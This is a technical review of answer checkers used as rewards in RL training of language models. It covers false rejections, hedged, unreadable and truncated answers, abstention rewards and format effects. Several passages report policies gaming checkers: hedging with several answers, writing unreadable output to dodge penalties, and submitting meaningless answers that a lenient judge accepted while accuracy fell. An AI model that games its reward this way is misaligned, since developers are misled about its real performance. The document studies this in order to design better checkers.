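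Whether a checker should accept boxes, units and phrases such as "The answer is" depends on its contract. The string normaliser accepted none of the boxed answers, but it is not designed to extract answers from boxes, so Xin counts this as a difference in specification. Math-Verify accepted 75.1% of the boxed answers in its LaTeX configuration and 8.0% in its plain-expression configuration. It accepted all answers in scientific notation in the LaTeX configuration and none in the plain-expression configuration, and the string normaliser also accepted none. Separating defects from differences in specification helps someone repairing the software, but a policy loses the same reward whether the checker has a defect or the developer has chosen one with the wrong contract.

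The matrix also affects the ranking in the table. The string normaliser rejected every unreduced fraction and every rewritten set, 2,696 pairs in total, but these categories are outside its contract. Over all 31,266 pairs, its acceptance rate would be 87.0%, almost the same as the cascade's, and the plain-expression configuration's would fall to about 42%. Xin says the acceptance rates come from identical inputs, but the published rates leave out different categories for different checkers.

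Unreduced fractions also show a limit of Xin's method, which treats any rejection of an equivalent answer as a provable false negative. Rewriting 1/3 as 12/36 preserves the value, but 12/36 is wrong if the question asks for lowest terms. All 2,062 pairs in this category have that ambiguity, and the LaTeX configuration of Math-Verify accepted every one.

#### Full stops and line breaks

Earlier guidance from Hugging Face said that a standard evaluator accepts about 94% of reference answers as equal to themselves, and blamed LaTeX parsing for the rest. Xin found a simpler cause, whitespace and punctuation, which accounted for 93.0% of in-contract failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% in its plain-expression configuration. For instance, the LaTeX configuration accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break.

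The 93.0% figure depends partly on the mix of tests. Whitespace and punctuation changes made up 15,704 of the 31,266 pairs, since almost any answer can take an extra full stop but few contain a set or a square root. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation pairs and 37.5% of the rewritten sets. Sets contributed only 3.8% of the failures because there were 634 of them. On a dataset with many set-valued answers, fixing how the checker handles punctuation would leave many of the failures.

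Extraction also determines how much punctuation matters. If a model writes `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}.`, a brace-matching extractor drops the full stop because it is outside the box. The full stop is included in the comparison if it is inside the box or if the extractor takes the whole line.

Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but according to the README, the default uses LaTeX and plain-expression extraction together. The audit tested the two separately. Its published rates imply that about 86% of the pairs passed under at least one configuration, compared with 79.9% under LaTeX alone. The combined default selects one match by priority, so its acceptance rate could differ from both figures.

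#### Coverage

Xin reports coverage so that crashes are not mistaken for verdicts. Otherwise, a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false positive rate of zero. The audit reports such cases as "not applicable". Each check ran in its own process with a five-second limit, so one crash or timeout could not affect the others.

The cascade failed only by crashing, which it did on 3,967 equivalent pairs, more than half of them unreduced fractions. The string normaliser returned a verdict on every pair and failed by rejecting equivalent ones. Xin describes the two checkers as failing for opposite reasons, which is useful to a developer because the cascade needs a better parser and the string normaliser needs better rules. But the published counts imply that the string normaliser rejected nearly every pair on which the cascade crashed. If a training system gives no reward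 for a crash, a policy would therefore receive almost the same rewards from either checker on these answers.

#### How far the audit applies

Real models do not produce these rewrites in equal proportions, so the rates don't predict how many correct responses a checker will reject in practice. The proportions also affect the audit's own results. Removing the synthetic answers lowers the string normaliser's acceptance rate from 95.2% to 87.8%, just below the cascade's 88.3%. The top two checkers therefore change places, although the paper says that the ordering is preserved. The gap between the highest and lowest rates also shrinks from about 41 points to 31.

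Xin, an independent researcher, is the paper's only author, so the contract assignments rest on one person's judgement. Xin acknowledges this and has published the matrix, with the code and individual verdicts, so that others can contest it. The audit covers only open checkers. It includes no training runs, so it cannot show how any of these errors would affect a policy.

#### Off by one

The audit's clearest false positives came from the cascade's numerical tolerance. Xin changed whole-number references by 1 in either direction and ran each checker on the resulting wrong answers. The cascade accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected all of them when it was smaller. The other three checkers rejected every wrong answer.

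With a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a checker accepts an answer that is off by one exactly when |r|, the absolute value of the reference, is at least 10,000, because the relative error is 1/|r|. For a reference of 1,000,000, it accepts any answer within 100. The cascade's overall false positive rate on these tests was 16.0%, but that rate depends only on how many of the 1,287 references were large. On AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, it would be zero.

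Counting problems often have large answers, and off-by-one errors are common. A set of 14 elements has 16,383 non-empty subsets. A policy that mistakenly counts the empty set answers 16,384, a relative error of about 0.00006, and earns the reward. If it makes the same mistake with a set of 10 elements, it answers 1,024 instead of 1,023 and earns no reward.

ModelScope's module uses the same tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for whole numbers, so this error can occur in training code as well as in Xin's reference cascade. Reducing the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, as in NVIDIA's sample, only raises the threshold to 1,000,000. A checker can avoid the problem by comparing whole numbers exactly and using a tolerance only where the question calls for rounding.

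## Scoring answers that are unreadable or hedged

After extraction and parsing, the checker may have no readable answer or several that disagree, but the training algorithm still needs a score. Developers can give such a response full credit, partial credit, zero or a negative score. They can also leave it out of the update or pass it to a second checker that reads more formats.

Some systems combine these options. *VeriLogic* (2026), a method for training models on logical reasoning, masks unparseable reasoning paths so that they do not affect the update, but gives unparseable final answers a reward of zero.

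### What a zero costs

A checker that gives zero to an answer it cannot read treats the answer as certainly wrong, although the answer could deserve either 0 or 1. Zero is therefore the lowest score consistent with the evidence, not a neutral one. If 60% of unreadable answers are correct, they deserve 0.6 on average, so a score of zero is too low by 0.6 on average. In this sense, zero penalizes the policy for the checker's uncertainty.

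Scoring an unreadable answer as 0 penalizes only correct answers, because a wrong answer would have earned 0 anyway. The policy therefore can't earn more on any problem by being unreadable. If unreadable answers instead earn partial credit of 0.5, a policy with a 30% chance of being right scores higher on average by writing something unreadable than by stating its best guess.

### A break-even rule

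A simple cost calculation, made here and not taken from a published paper, shows when rejection is the better choice. Suppose an ambiguous answer is correct with probability q, a false positive costs c_FP and a false negative costs c_FN. The expected costs are:

Accept: (1 − q) · c_FP

Reject: q · c_FN

Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

q < c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the checker should reject answers that are less than 50% likely to be correct. If a false positive is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 75%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives are generally more harmful in training, which would put the threshold above 50%.

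The share of unreadable answers that are correct, q, can change during training because the policy adapts to the checker's rule. Suppose that before training the policy writes 100 unreadable answers, all because of slips in notation, and 60 of them are correct. If wrongly accepting an answer is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the checker should accept them. The policy may then learn to write unreadable answers to problems it cannot solve. If this adds 200 unreadable answers, of which only 20 are correct, q falls to 80/300, or 0.27, and the checker should now reject them. A developer who measured q only before training would keep accepting unreadable answers.

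Rejection tends to have the opposite effect, because the policy can learn the required notation, as it learned to write tags in the small GSM8K experiment.

### One unreadable answer in a group of eight

Under GRPO, the effect of a score also depends on the other scores in its group. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem and four are correct, but the checker cannot read one of those four. The four wrong responses are readable and earn 0. The table shows the resulting advantages.

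| Score for the unreadable response | Its advantage | Three readable correct responses | Four wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit (1) | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Half credit (0.5) | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| Zero | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Negative (−1) | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| Excluded | 0 | +1.15 | −0.87 |

A second checker would return 1 or 0, which leads to the first row or the third.

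With a score of zero, the update discourages this sound derivation as strongly as the wrong ones. A score of −1 discourages it more than twice as strongly, and discourages the four wrong responses only half as much, because it lowers the average GRPO compares them with. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and only one is unreadable, a score of −1 gives the unreadable response an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38 each, so the update makes readable wrong answers more probable.

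A smaller penalty would not help in that group. When seven rewards are equal and one differs, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference, so a penalty of 0.1 has almost the same effect as a penalty of 1. Similarly, if seven responses earn 0 and the eighth earns partial credit of 0.1, the eighth has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.

An unreadable answer can get a negative reward without being penalized more than a wrong one. *DAPO* (2025) gives a reward of 1 to answers that match the reference and −1 to all others, whether wrong or unreadable. GRPO therefore produces the same advantages as it would with rewards of 1 and 0.

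Excluding the response avoids penalizing a sound derivation, but it also fails to penalize unreadable responses that are wrong, so training does less to make the policy write clearly. The last row of the table assumes that the developer removes the response before computing the group's average. If the developer instead counts it as 0 in the average and then masks its tokens, the other responses keep the advantages in the "Zero" row.

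### Rewards and penalties for format

Many developers score format separately from correctness. In *When Silence Is Golden*, a study of questions about dates and periods, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) add 0.5 to the reward if the response puts its reasoning and answer in the right tags. Subtracting 0.5 for missing tags instead would have the same effect under GRPO, since adding a constant to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

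The main argument for a format reward is that a policy can't learn from a reward it never receives. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models only when they produced a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. They argue that a denser reward, such as one based on the edit distance between the response and the target, can teach behaviour that the model almost never shows at first.

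A required tag is also a fixed string, so this toy task is a fair model of learning a format. If a policy writes the tag in 0.5% of its responses, only about 4% of groups of eight contain a tagged response. Under a strict checker, that response gets no reward unless its answer is also correct. A separate format reward lets the policy learn from every group that contains a tagged response.

But a format reward also rewards wrong answers. If all eight responses are wrong and only one has tags, the update strongly favours that one, even if the format reward is small. Measured accuracy collapsed in the GSM8K run that rewarded only format. If correctness is rewarded too, the problem should fade once every response has tags, because only correctness then distinguishes them.

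### Hedged answers

Suppose a policy has three candidate answers to a problem, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct. It can either give the most likely one or list all three. The table shows the expected reward for each choice.

| How the checker treats several answers | List all three | Give only the best |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts if any of them matches | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes the last one | 0.5 at most | 0.5 |
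| Divides the credit by the number of answers | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Rejects | 0 | 0.5 |

If a checker accepts a response when any of its answers is correct, the policy can double its reward by giving two answers, without getting better at the problem. Scoring only the last answer removes the incentive to hedge, because listing other answers before its best one earns nothing extra. But it doesn't penalize hedging, so a policy that already hedges has no incentive to stop.

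Dividing the credit among the listed answers keeps hedging from raising the expected reward, which becomes the average of the answers' probabilities of being correct and can't exceed the largest of them. Under GRPO, however, if the other seven responses to a hard problem are wrong, a three-way hedge that earns one third of the credit gets the same reinforcement as a single correct answer would. Rejection is the only rule in the table under which a hedge never earns a positive reward.

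Rejecting every response with more than one value would be a mistake. For example, the equation 2x² − x − 3 = 0 has two solutions, so the correct answer is "−1 or 3/2". The same response would be a hedge if the problem asked for the positive solution. A checker that sees only the response can't distinguish the two cases.

A checker can usually use the reference answer to distinguish a hedge from a complete answer with several values. If the reference contains two values, the checker can require exactly those two, in any order, so a response that gives only one correctly fails. If the reference contains only 3/2, the checker can reject "−1 or 3/2" as a hedge. The checker should first merge equal values, so that a response that boxes 3/2 and then 1.5 doesn't count as a hedge.

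A checker can correctly score answers to a question with two solutions only if the reference lists both. If the dataset stores just one, the checker would reject the full answer and accept half of it. The prompt can ask for all solutions in a single box. A strict checker can then treat a second box with a different value as a sign of hedging and still accept two-valued answers.

### Honest abstention

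A policy that writes "I don't know" is also uncertain, but unlike one that hedges, it gives up the chance of being rewarded for a correct answer. If the checker gives 0 to hedges, abstentions and wrong answers alike, the policy has no reason to abstain, since even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading that gives no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten benchmarks they examined grade this way. They argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most tests reward guessing.

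To make abstention worthwhile, wrong answers have to cost more than abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. If the policy's confidence, its probability of being right, is p, the expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the confidence p is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9.

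Kalai and colleagues use the same rule but start from the confidence threshold t and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) They also propose stating the threshold in the prompt, because otherwise the best behaviour depends on a penalty the model isn't given. With a stated threshold, a single model could do well at every threshold.

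*TIAR* (2026) objects that a fixed scheme of +1, 0 and −1 always sets the threshold at 0.5, however hard the questions are. It varies the abstention reward with the policy's success rate on the question, from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. At a success rate of 0.5, abstaining and answering are both worth 0, so the break-even point stays the same, but the gap between the two choices widens on either side of it. For example, on a question that the policy always fails, abstaining earns 1 instead of 0, as much as a correct answer.

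#### Unreadable answers under an error penalty

If wrong answers score −λ and unreadable ones score 0, a policy can abstain without declaring it by writing something unreadable. A developer can prevent this by scoring unreadable answers −λ too, but then rejecting a correct answer as unreadable lowers the policy's reward by 1 + λ instead of 1.

Penalising correct answers that the checker fails to recognise also raises the confidence a policy needs before answering improves its expected score. Suppose the checker recognises only 90% of correct answers and deducts λ points for the rest. Answering then improves the expected score only if 0.9p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, the required confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.83. With λ = 9, it rises from 0.9 to 1, so even a policy that is certain of its answer gains nothing by giving it. The rule-based checkers in Gupta and Joshi's survey miss a similar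 share of correct answers, so a developer who wants a high confidence threshold may first need a better parser.

### Abstention rewards in training

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They varied the reward r for abstaining. The break-even confidence, above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining, is (1 + r)/2. They reported the percentages of correct, wrong and abstaining responses.

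| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the questions it chose to answer. When the break-even confidence rose from 0.375 to 0.5, past Granite's average accuracy, the model went from answering almost everything to abstaining on most questions. This is roughly what would happen if the policy had learned how often it is right overall but could not judge individual questions well.

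Qwen was more selective. With a reward of 0.3, it was right on 82% of the questions it answered, up from 71% before training. But the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by 17 percentage points, about as much as the share it answered wrongly.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce wrong answers without severely harming accuracy. For Qwen, whether this holds depends on the baseline. The untrained model was wrong on 32.5% of the questions when it could not abstain and on 27.3% when it could. Training with a reward of 0 for abstaining then barely changed the share of wrong answers (27.0%) but reduced the share of correct ones from 65.4% to 55.7%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

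Abstention was harder to teach on open-ended mathematics. Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems before training and on none after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration, since GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model almost never produces. Another likely reason is that Granite already solved 46% of the problems before training, and answering earns more reward on average than abstaining once accuracy exceeds 37.5%.

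They also tried teaching the model to abstain by imitation before reinforcement learning, but it then abstained too readily. With an abstention reward of −0.5, it abstained on 44.4% of problems, although answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining at any confidence above 0.25. With a reward of 0, it abstained on 96.1% and solved only 1.9%.

#### All or nothing

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found an even sharper switch on GSM8K. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, earned 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong or unparseable answer. It was right on 70.1% of the questions it answered, so answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when λ is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

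Two runs with a quarter of that penalty abstained on 1% and 3% of 500 test problems after 100 steps. With four times the penalty, both runs abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. The break-even confidence at that penalty is about 0.90, so answering would probably have scored higher than abstaining on many of those problems. The policy had learned to abstain whether or not it could solve the problem.

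The switch did not come exactly where the average predicts. A run with 1.25 times the break-even penalty still answered 94% of the problems at step 100. This was the only run at that penalty, and it may have been too short for the policy to change.

GRPO also makes it hard to recover from universal abstention. If all eight responses in a group say "I don't know", they all earn 0 and the group gives no gradient. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues recommend, which were designed with evaluation in mind. Even when a penalty makes abstention the best choice on hard questions, training may not produce a policy that abstains only on those questions.

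#### Questions that have no answer

Some developers avoid measuring confidence by rewarding abstention only on questions labelled unanswerable. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a boxed "I don't know" on such a question earns 0.3, and a correct explanation of what information is missing earns another 0.7. Anything else earns 0. The explanation bonus rewards the policy for doing more than repeating a stock phrase, but a second model must judge the explanation.

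Zhou and colleagues give 1 point for "No Answer" on an unanswerable question and 0 for the same response on an answerable one. Correct answers earn up to 2 points, one for an exact match and up to one for overlap with the reference wording. This favours answering, because if the model's answer would earn the full 2 points on an answerable question, abstaining scores higher on average only when the question is more than two-thirds likely to be unanswerable. Their trained model with 1.5 billion parameters recognised unanswerable questions better than a version trained only by imitation, but still showed signs of overconfidence.

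### Responses that run out of tokens

Truncated responses usually have no final answer, so a strict checker gives them the same score as a wrong answer. *DAPO* argues that this adds noise to the reward, because the policy may have been reasoning well when it reached the length limit. Masking these responses from the loss raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30 to 36.

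*DAPO* also adds a length penalty to encourage the policy to finish. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then rises linearly to 1 at the hard limit of 20,480. A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. The score rose from 38 to 41 when the developers added this penalty, but they introduced their changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

#### When masking helps

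*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a negative reward at four successive token limits while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, masking did slightly worse than the negative reward, scoring 70.2 against 71.4 on the 2024 AIME and 45.1 against 48.0 on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

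The AIME difference is little more than the random variation between evaluations, since each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The explanation in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* is that with a generous token limit, few sound responses run out of tokens, and penalising those that do teaches the policy to be concise. The policy trained without masking still scored slightly higher when its responses could be up to 64,000 tokens long.

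Gupta and Joshi summarise this evidence as showing that masking helps at short generation budgets but not at long ones. The share of responses that reach the limit probably matters more than the limit itself, which would explain why *DAPO* gained from masking at 16,000 tokens or more. The evidence at short budgets is also mixed, because Skywork's developers saw no clear benefit at 8,000 tokens.

Masking can also fail when truncation is very common. Verma describes a run in which many sound responses were longer than the limit. Masking them left too few responses in each group to produce different rewards, and training stalled without any sign of it in the loss. Raising the limit so that the responses could finish fixed the problem.

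*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, found that masking every truncated response made performance rise quickly and then fall. Masking only some of them was more stable and reached higher final performance. The method does not mask responses that are known to be incorrect or that end in repetition, so a policy that has fallen into a loop still gets a low reward. It detects repetition by comparing the last 128 tokens with the 128 before them. It masks a set proportion of the other truncated responses.

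#### Teaching the policy to finish

Without masking, the length limit pushes the policy to write less. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses exceeded a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start of training, but the share soon fell and stayed low. Some developers use this effect on purpose. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a correct response a score of 1 if it stays within a length limit and 0 if it doesn't. Staying within the limit is then part of the task, so rejecting a correct response for its length is no longer an error.

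Truncating responses during training can reduce accuracy. *DLER* (2025) found that when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO with truncation, its responses grew shorter but its accuracy on the AIME declined. *DLER* attributes the decline to truncation increasing the variance of rewards within each group. Normalising rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group kept accuracy stable while responses still became shorter.

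A truncated response may also contain finished answers. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) has the policy answer several questions in one response. In one example, four truncated responses contain zero, one, two and one correct answers. If each response was meant to answer three questions, the rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the policy can learn from the differences. Masking all four would discard that information, so the checker has to score the finished answers in an incomplete response.

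## Correct answers that strict checkers reject

To measure how often checkers reject correct answers, researchers have to collect real model responses and use a more reliable judge to decide which ones are correct.

*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics. The researchers sampled 1,000 problems from each of four datasets that developers use for RLVR: MATH, DeepscaleR, ORZ-Math and Skywork-OR1. They collected 8,000 responses from four models. Two, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, write short solutions. The other two, which DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before answering.

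OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled each extracted answer as correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference answer. To check the labels, two people independently judged 1,000 examples. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because GPT-4o judged extracted answers, it would also miss any correct answer that the extractor missed altogether, so the study mostly measures errors in parsing and comparison.

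Huang and colleagues compared three rule-based checkers. The one in VERL, a training library, mainly compares strings, while Alibaba's Qwen-Math checker and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also interpret LaTeX. The table gives their recall on responses from the larger, 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The last column comes from a separate test on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance.

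| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on the four mathematics datasets and 0.98 on the fifth dataset, so nearly all the errors were false rejections. Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86%, but that figure matches only the VERL checker. The other two checkers average 92% and 93% on the four mathematics datasets. Replacing string comparison with Math-Verify would therefore avoid about half of the false rejections.

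### Which correct answers fail

Many of the rejected answers were equivalent forms that a reader who knows some mathematics would accept. One problem asks for the number of points inside an n-sided polygon where its diagonals cross. The reference is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose four corners from n, and the model wrote the same quantity as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A checker can match the two only if it can interpret the C notation.

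A strict checker can also reject a correct answer because its units differ from the reference's. In another problem, the reference for an angle was π/4 and the model answered 45°. Huang and colleagues also mention "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a checker can match only if it converts units. Some normalisers delete units instead, which would leave 3 and 180.

The four mathematics datasets are an easy case because their developers chose short answers that rules can check. Answers in WebInstruct-Verified are more varied, and Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct ones. Software designed to read formulas has particular trouble with answers in words, such as "Answer: north" on MATH-500. Xin's audit of constructed variants found that sets can fail too, although few of the real references in it were sets.

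A strict checker therefore rejects few correct answers from a policy that trains on whole-number answers. Most of the wrongly rejected answers are in algebra, geometry and subjects outside mathematics.

### Stronger models lose more correct answers

Math-Verify's recall averaged about 0.92 on the two DeepSeek models, lower than on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve complex problems that the others can't, and that the checker misjudges some of the resulting answers.

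Recall can fall in this way even if the checker treats every model alike. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer to 100 easy problems but only 70% of the correct answers to 50 hard ones. The checker's recall is 1.00 for a weak model that solves only the easy problems, but 135/150, or 0.90, for a strong model that solves all 150. The strong model gets no reward for 15 of its correct answers to the hard problems.

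A policy that improves during training may go through the same change, in which case an audit of its early responses would overstate how many of its later correct answers the checker will accept. Huang and colleagues don't give recall on the problems that every model solved, so part of the difference could also come from how the DeepSeek models write their answers.

### Why published rates differ

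Published false rejection rates vary widely. Cai and colleagues report false rejections on 10.4% of the 500 items in one test, while the TinyV paper, which introduces a small model that rechecks rejected answers, reports them in over 38% of responses. The checkers and datasets differ, and a false rejection rate can be calculated with at least three different denominators.

In the invented example of 1,000 responses, the strict checker rejected 60 of the 600 correct responses and 396 of the 400 wrong ones. The 60 false rejections were 10% of the correct responses, 6% of all responses and 13% of the rejected responses. If the policy had answered 900 questions correctly and the checker's error rates had stayed the same, false rejections would still have been 10% of the correct responses, but 9% of all responses and 48% of the rejected ones. The share of rejections that are false rises because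 a better policy produces fewer wrong answers for the checker to reject.

The real data show the same effect. Huang and colleagues also tested language models as judges on the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, and included a judge that guessed at random. The random judge's precision roughly estimates the share of rejections that were false, because the responses it marks correct are a random sample of the rejected ones.

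| Dataset | Share of correct responses that Math-Verify rejected | Estimated share of its rejections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 4.9% | 24% |
| DeepscaleR | 6.5% | 7% |
| ORZ-Math | 4.7% | 18% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 12.3% | 18% |

MATH has one of the lowest rates in the first column and the highest in the second, probably because the model solved most of the MATH problems and so gave few wrong answers to reject. The first column better indicates how much reward a policy loses. The second is more useful to a developer deciding whether to run a second check on rejected responses.

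### Training with fewer false rejections

To see whether these errors matter in training, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker. Math-Verify checks each response first, and a language model then checks only those that Math-Verify rejects. With general-verifier as the language model, recall on Skywork-OR1 rose from 0.877 to 0.976, while precision fell from 0.988 to 0.980.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with eight responses per problem, first with Math-Verify alone and then with different hybrids. The first two rows below give average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, and the third gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

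| Training data | Math-Verify alone | Hybrid that the policy did not exploit | Hybrid that the policy exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Recovering the rejected answers raised scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points. Training on Skywork-OR1 with Math-Verify alone achieved 17.7 of the hybrid's 19.6-point improvement over the untrained model, which averaged 41.0 on the mathematics benchmarks. Training can improve the policy even when the checker rejects many correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers, but the policy still improved from 36.4 to 41.4.

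The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 3.6 points is about seven questions. On Skywork-OR1, the hybrid did better on five of the six benchmarks but worse on Minerva Math, where it scored 35.3 against 38.6. Each score is the best result from its training run, so each includes some luck. The consistent direction across three datasets is better evidence than any single gap.

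The last column shows the risk of a more lenient checker. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge answers, which improved its precision and recall on the rejected responses. But during training, the policy learned to submit meaningless answers that this judge accepted. The policy's reward rose while its accuracy, as measured with GPT-4o, fell.

### The right answer in the wrong wrapper

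A model can also lose credit for a correct answer by writing it in another benchmark's format. GSM8K's solutions put four hash signs before the answer, while MATH's solutions put the answer in a box. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on both datasets, with prompts that asked for each dataset's own format. Three copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained with a different reward model, still learned to box their answers to GSM8K as well as MATH.

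| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 31.99 | 19.80 |
| SkyLlama | 0.00 | 35.80 |
| SeedX | 0.00 | 72.60 |
| SkyQwen | 0.00 | 67.00 |

The zeros on GSM8K result from the missing hash signs, since a model that solves 72.6% of a set of competition problems can almost certainly do some grade-school arithmetic. Feng and colleagues don't report how many of the boxed answers were correct, so the models' real accuracy on GSM8K is unknown.

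Feng and colleagues call this "format hacking", but the models gained nothing from it at evaluation. Neural reward models supplied the rewards during training and apparently did not penalise the wrong marker. The strict checker was used only at evaluation, where it scored a failure to follow instructions as a failure in mathematics. Using the wrong marker is still a real failure for a user whose software reads only the text after the hash signs.

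The untrained scores look wrong too. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports that Qwen3-8B scored 96.35% on MATH-500 under Math-Verify, nearly five times its MATH score here. Prompts and token limits could explain some of that difference. But when Feng and colleagues trained the model with a reward for matching the reference number, its GSM8K score rose from 31.99 to 95.30, and at least part of that rise probably came from formatting.

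#### A controlled version

In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested whether training a model on one answer format makes it worse at using another. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, rewarding either boxed answers or answers after hash signs, then asked every copy for both formats. They counted a response as compliant if it contained an answer in the requested format, even if the answer was wrong.

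Before training, the model used hash signs in 95.45% of its responses when asked to. After training with boxes, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. Almost every response that lacked the hash signs had a box instead. The same four runs also got worse under two other wordings of the request.

The reverse problem did not occur, since the copies trained on hash signs supplied a box in at least 99.55% of their responses when asked for one. The formats a model used before this training may therefore determine which ones it can lose. The fifth run also shows that the loss isn't inevitable, although it is hard to predict when runs differ only in their random seed.

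### The cost to exploration

A base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, may solve a problem without boxing the answer. If the checker rejects that response, the model gets no reward for finding the solution.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training base models with GRPO. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. The other gave −1 to any response that lacked the required format, such as a boxed answer. With the format penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already follow the format, did well at first, but later its accuracy declined and its reasoning became much shorter.

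Zeng and colleagues published this comparison only as curves, so the size of the loss is hard to state exactly. They do give figures for the reward without a format requirement, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 10.6 to 22.0 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 40.3 to 55.2.

The experiment tested something harsher than a strict checker that gives unboxed answers 0. Suppose a base model writes eight responses to a problem. Two are correct but unboxed, one is wrong and boxed, and five are wrong and unboxed. GRPO would assign these advantages:

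| Responses | Correctness only | 0 if unboxed | −1 if unboxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, unboxed | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| One wrong, boxed | −0.58 | 0 | +2.65 |
| Five wrong, unboxed | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

A score of 0 wastes the correct responses, but a penalty of −1 makes them less likely after the update and strongly favours the boxed wrong answer. This fits Zeng and colleagues' explanation that training pushed Llama towards the format and didn't teach it to answer correctly. Because of the penalty, their result can't show how much damage an ordinary strict checker would do.

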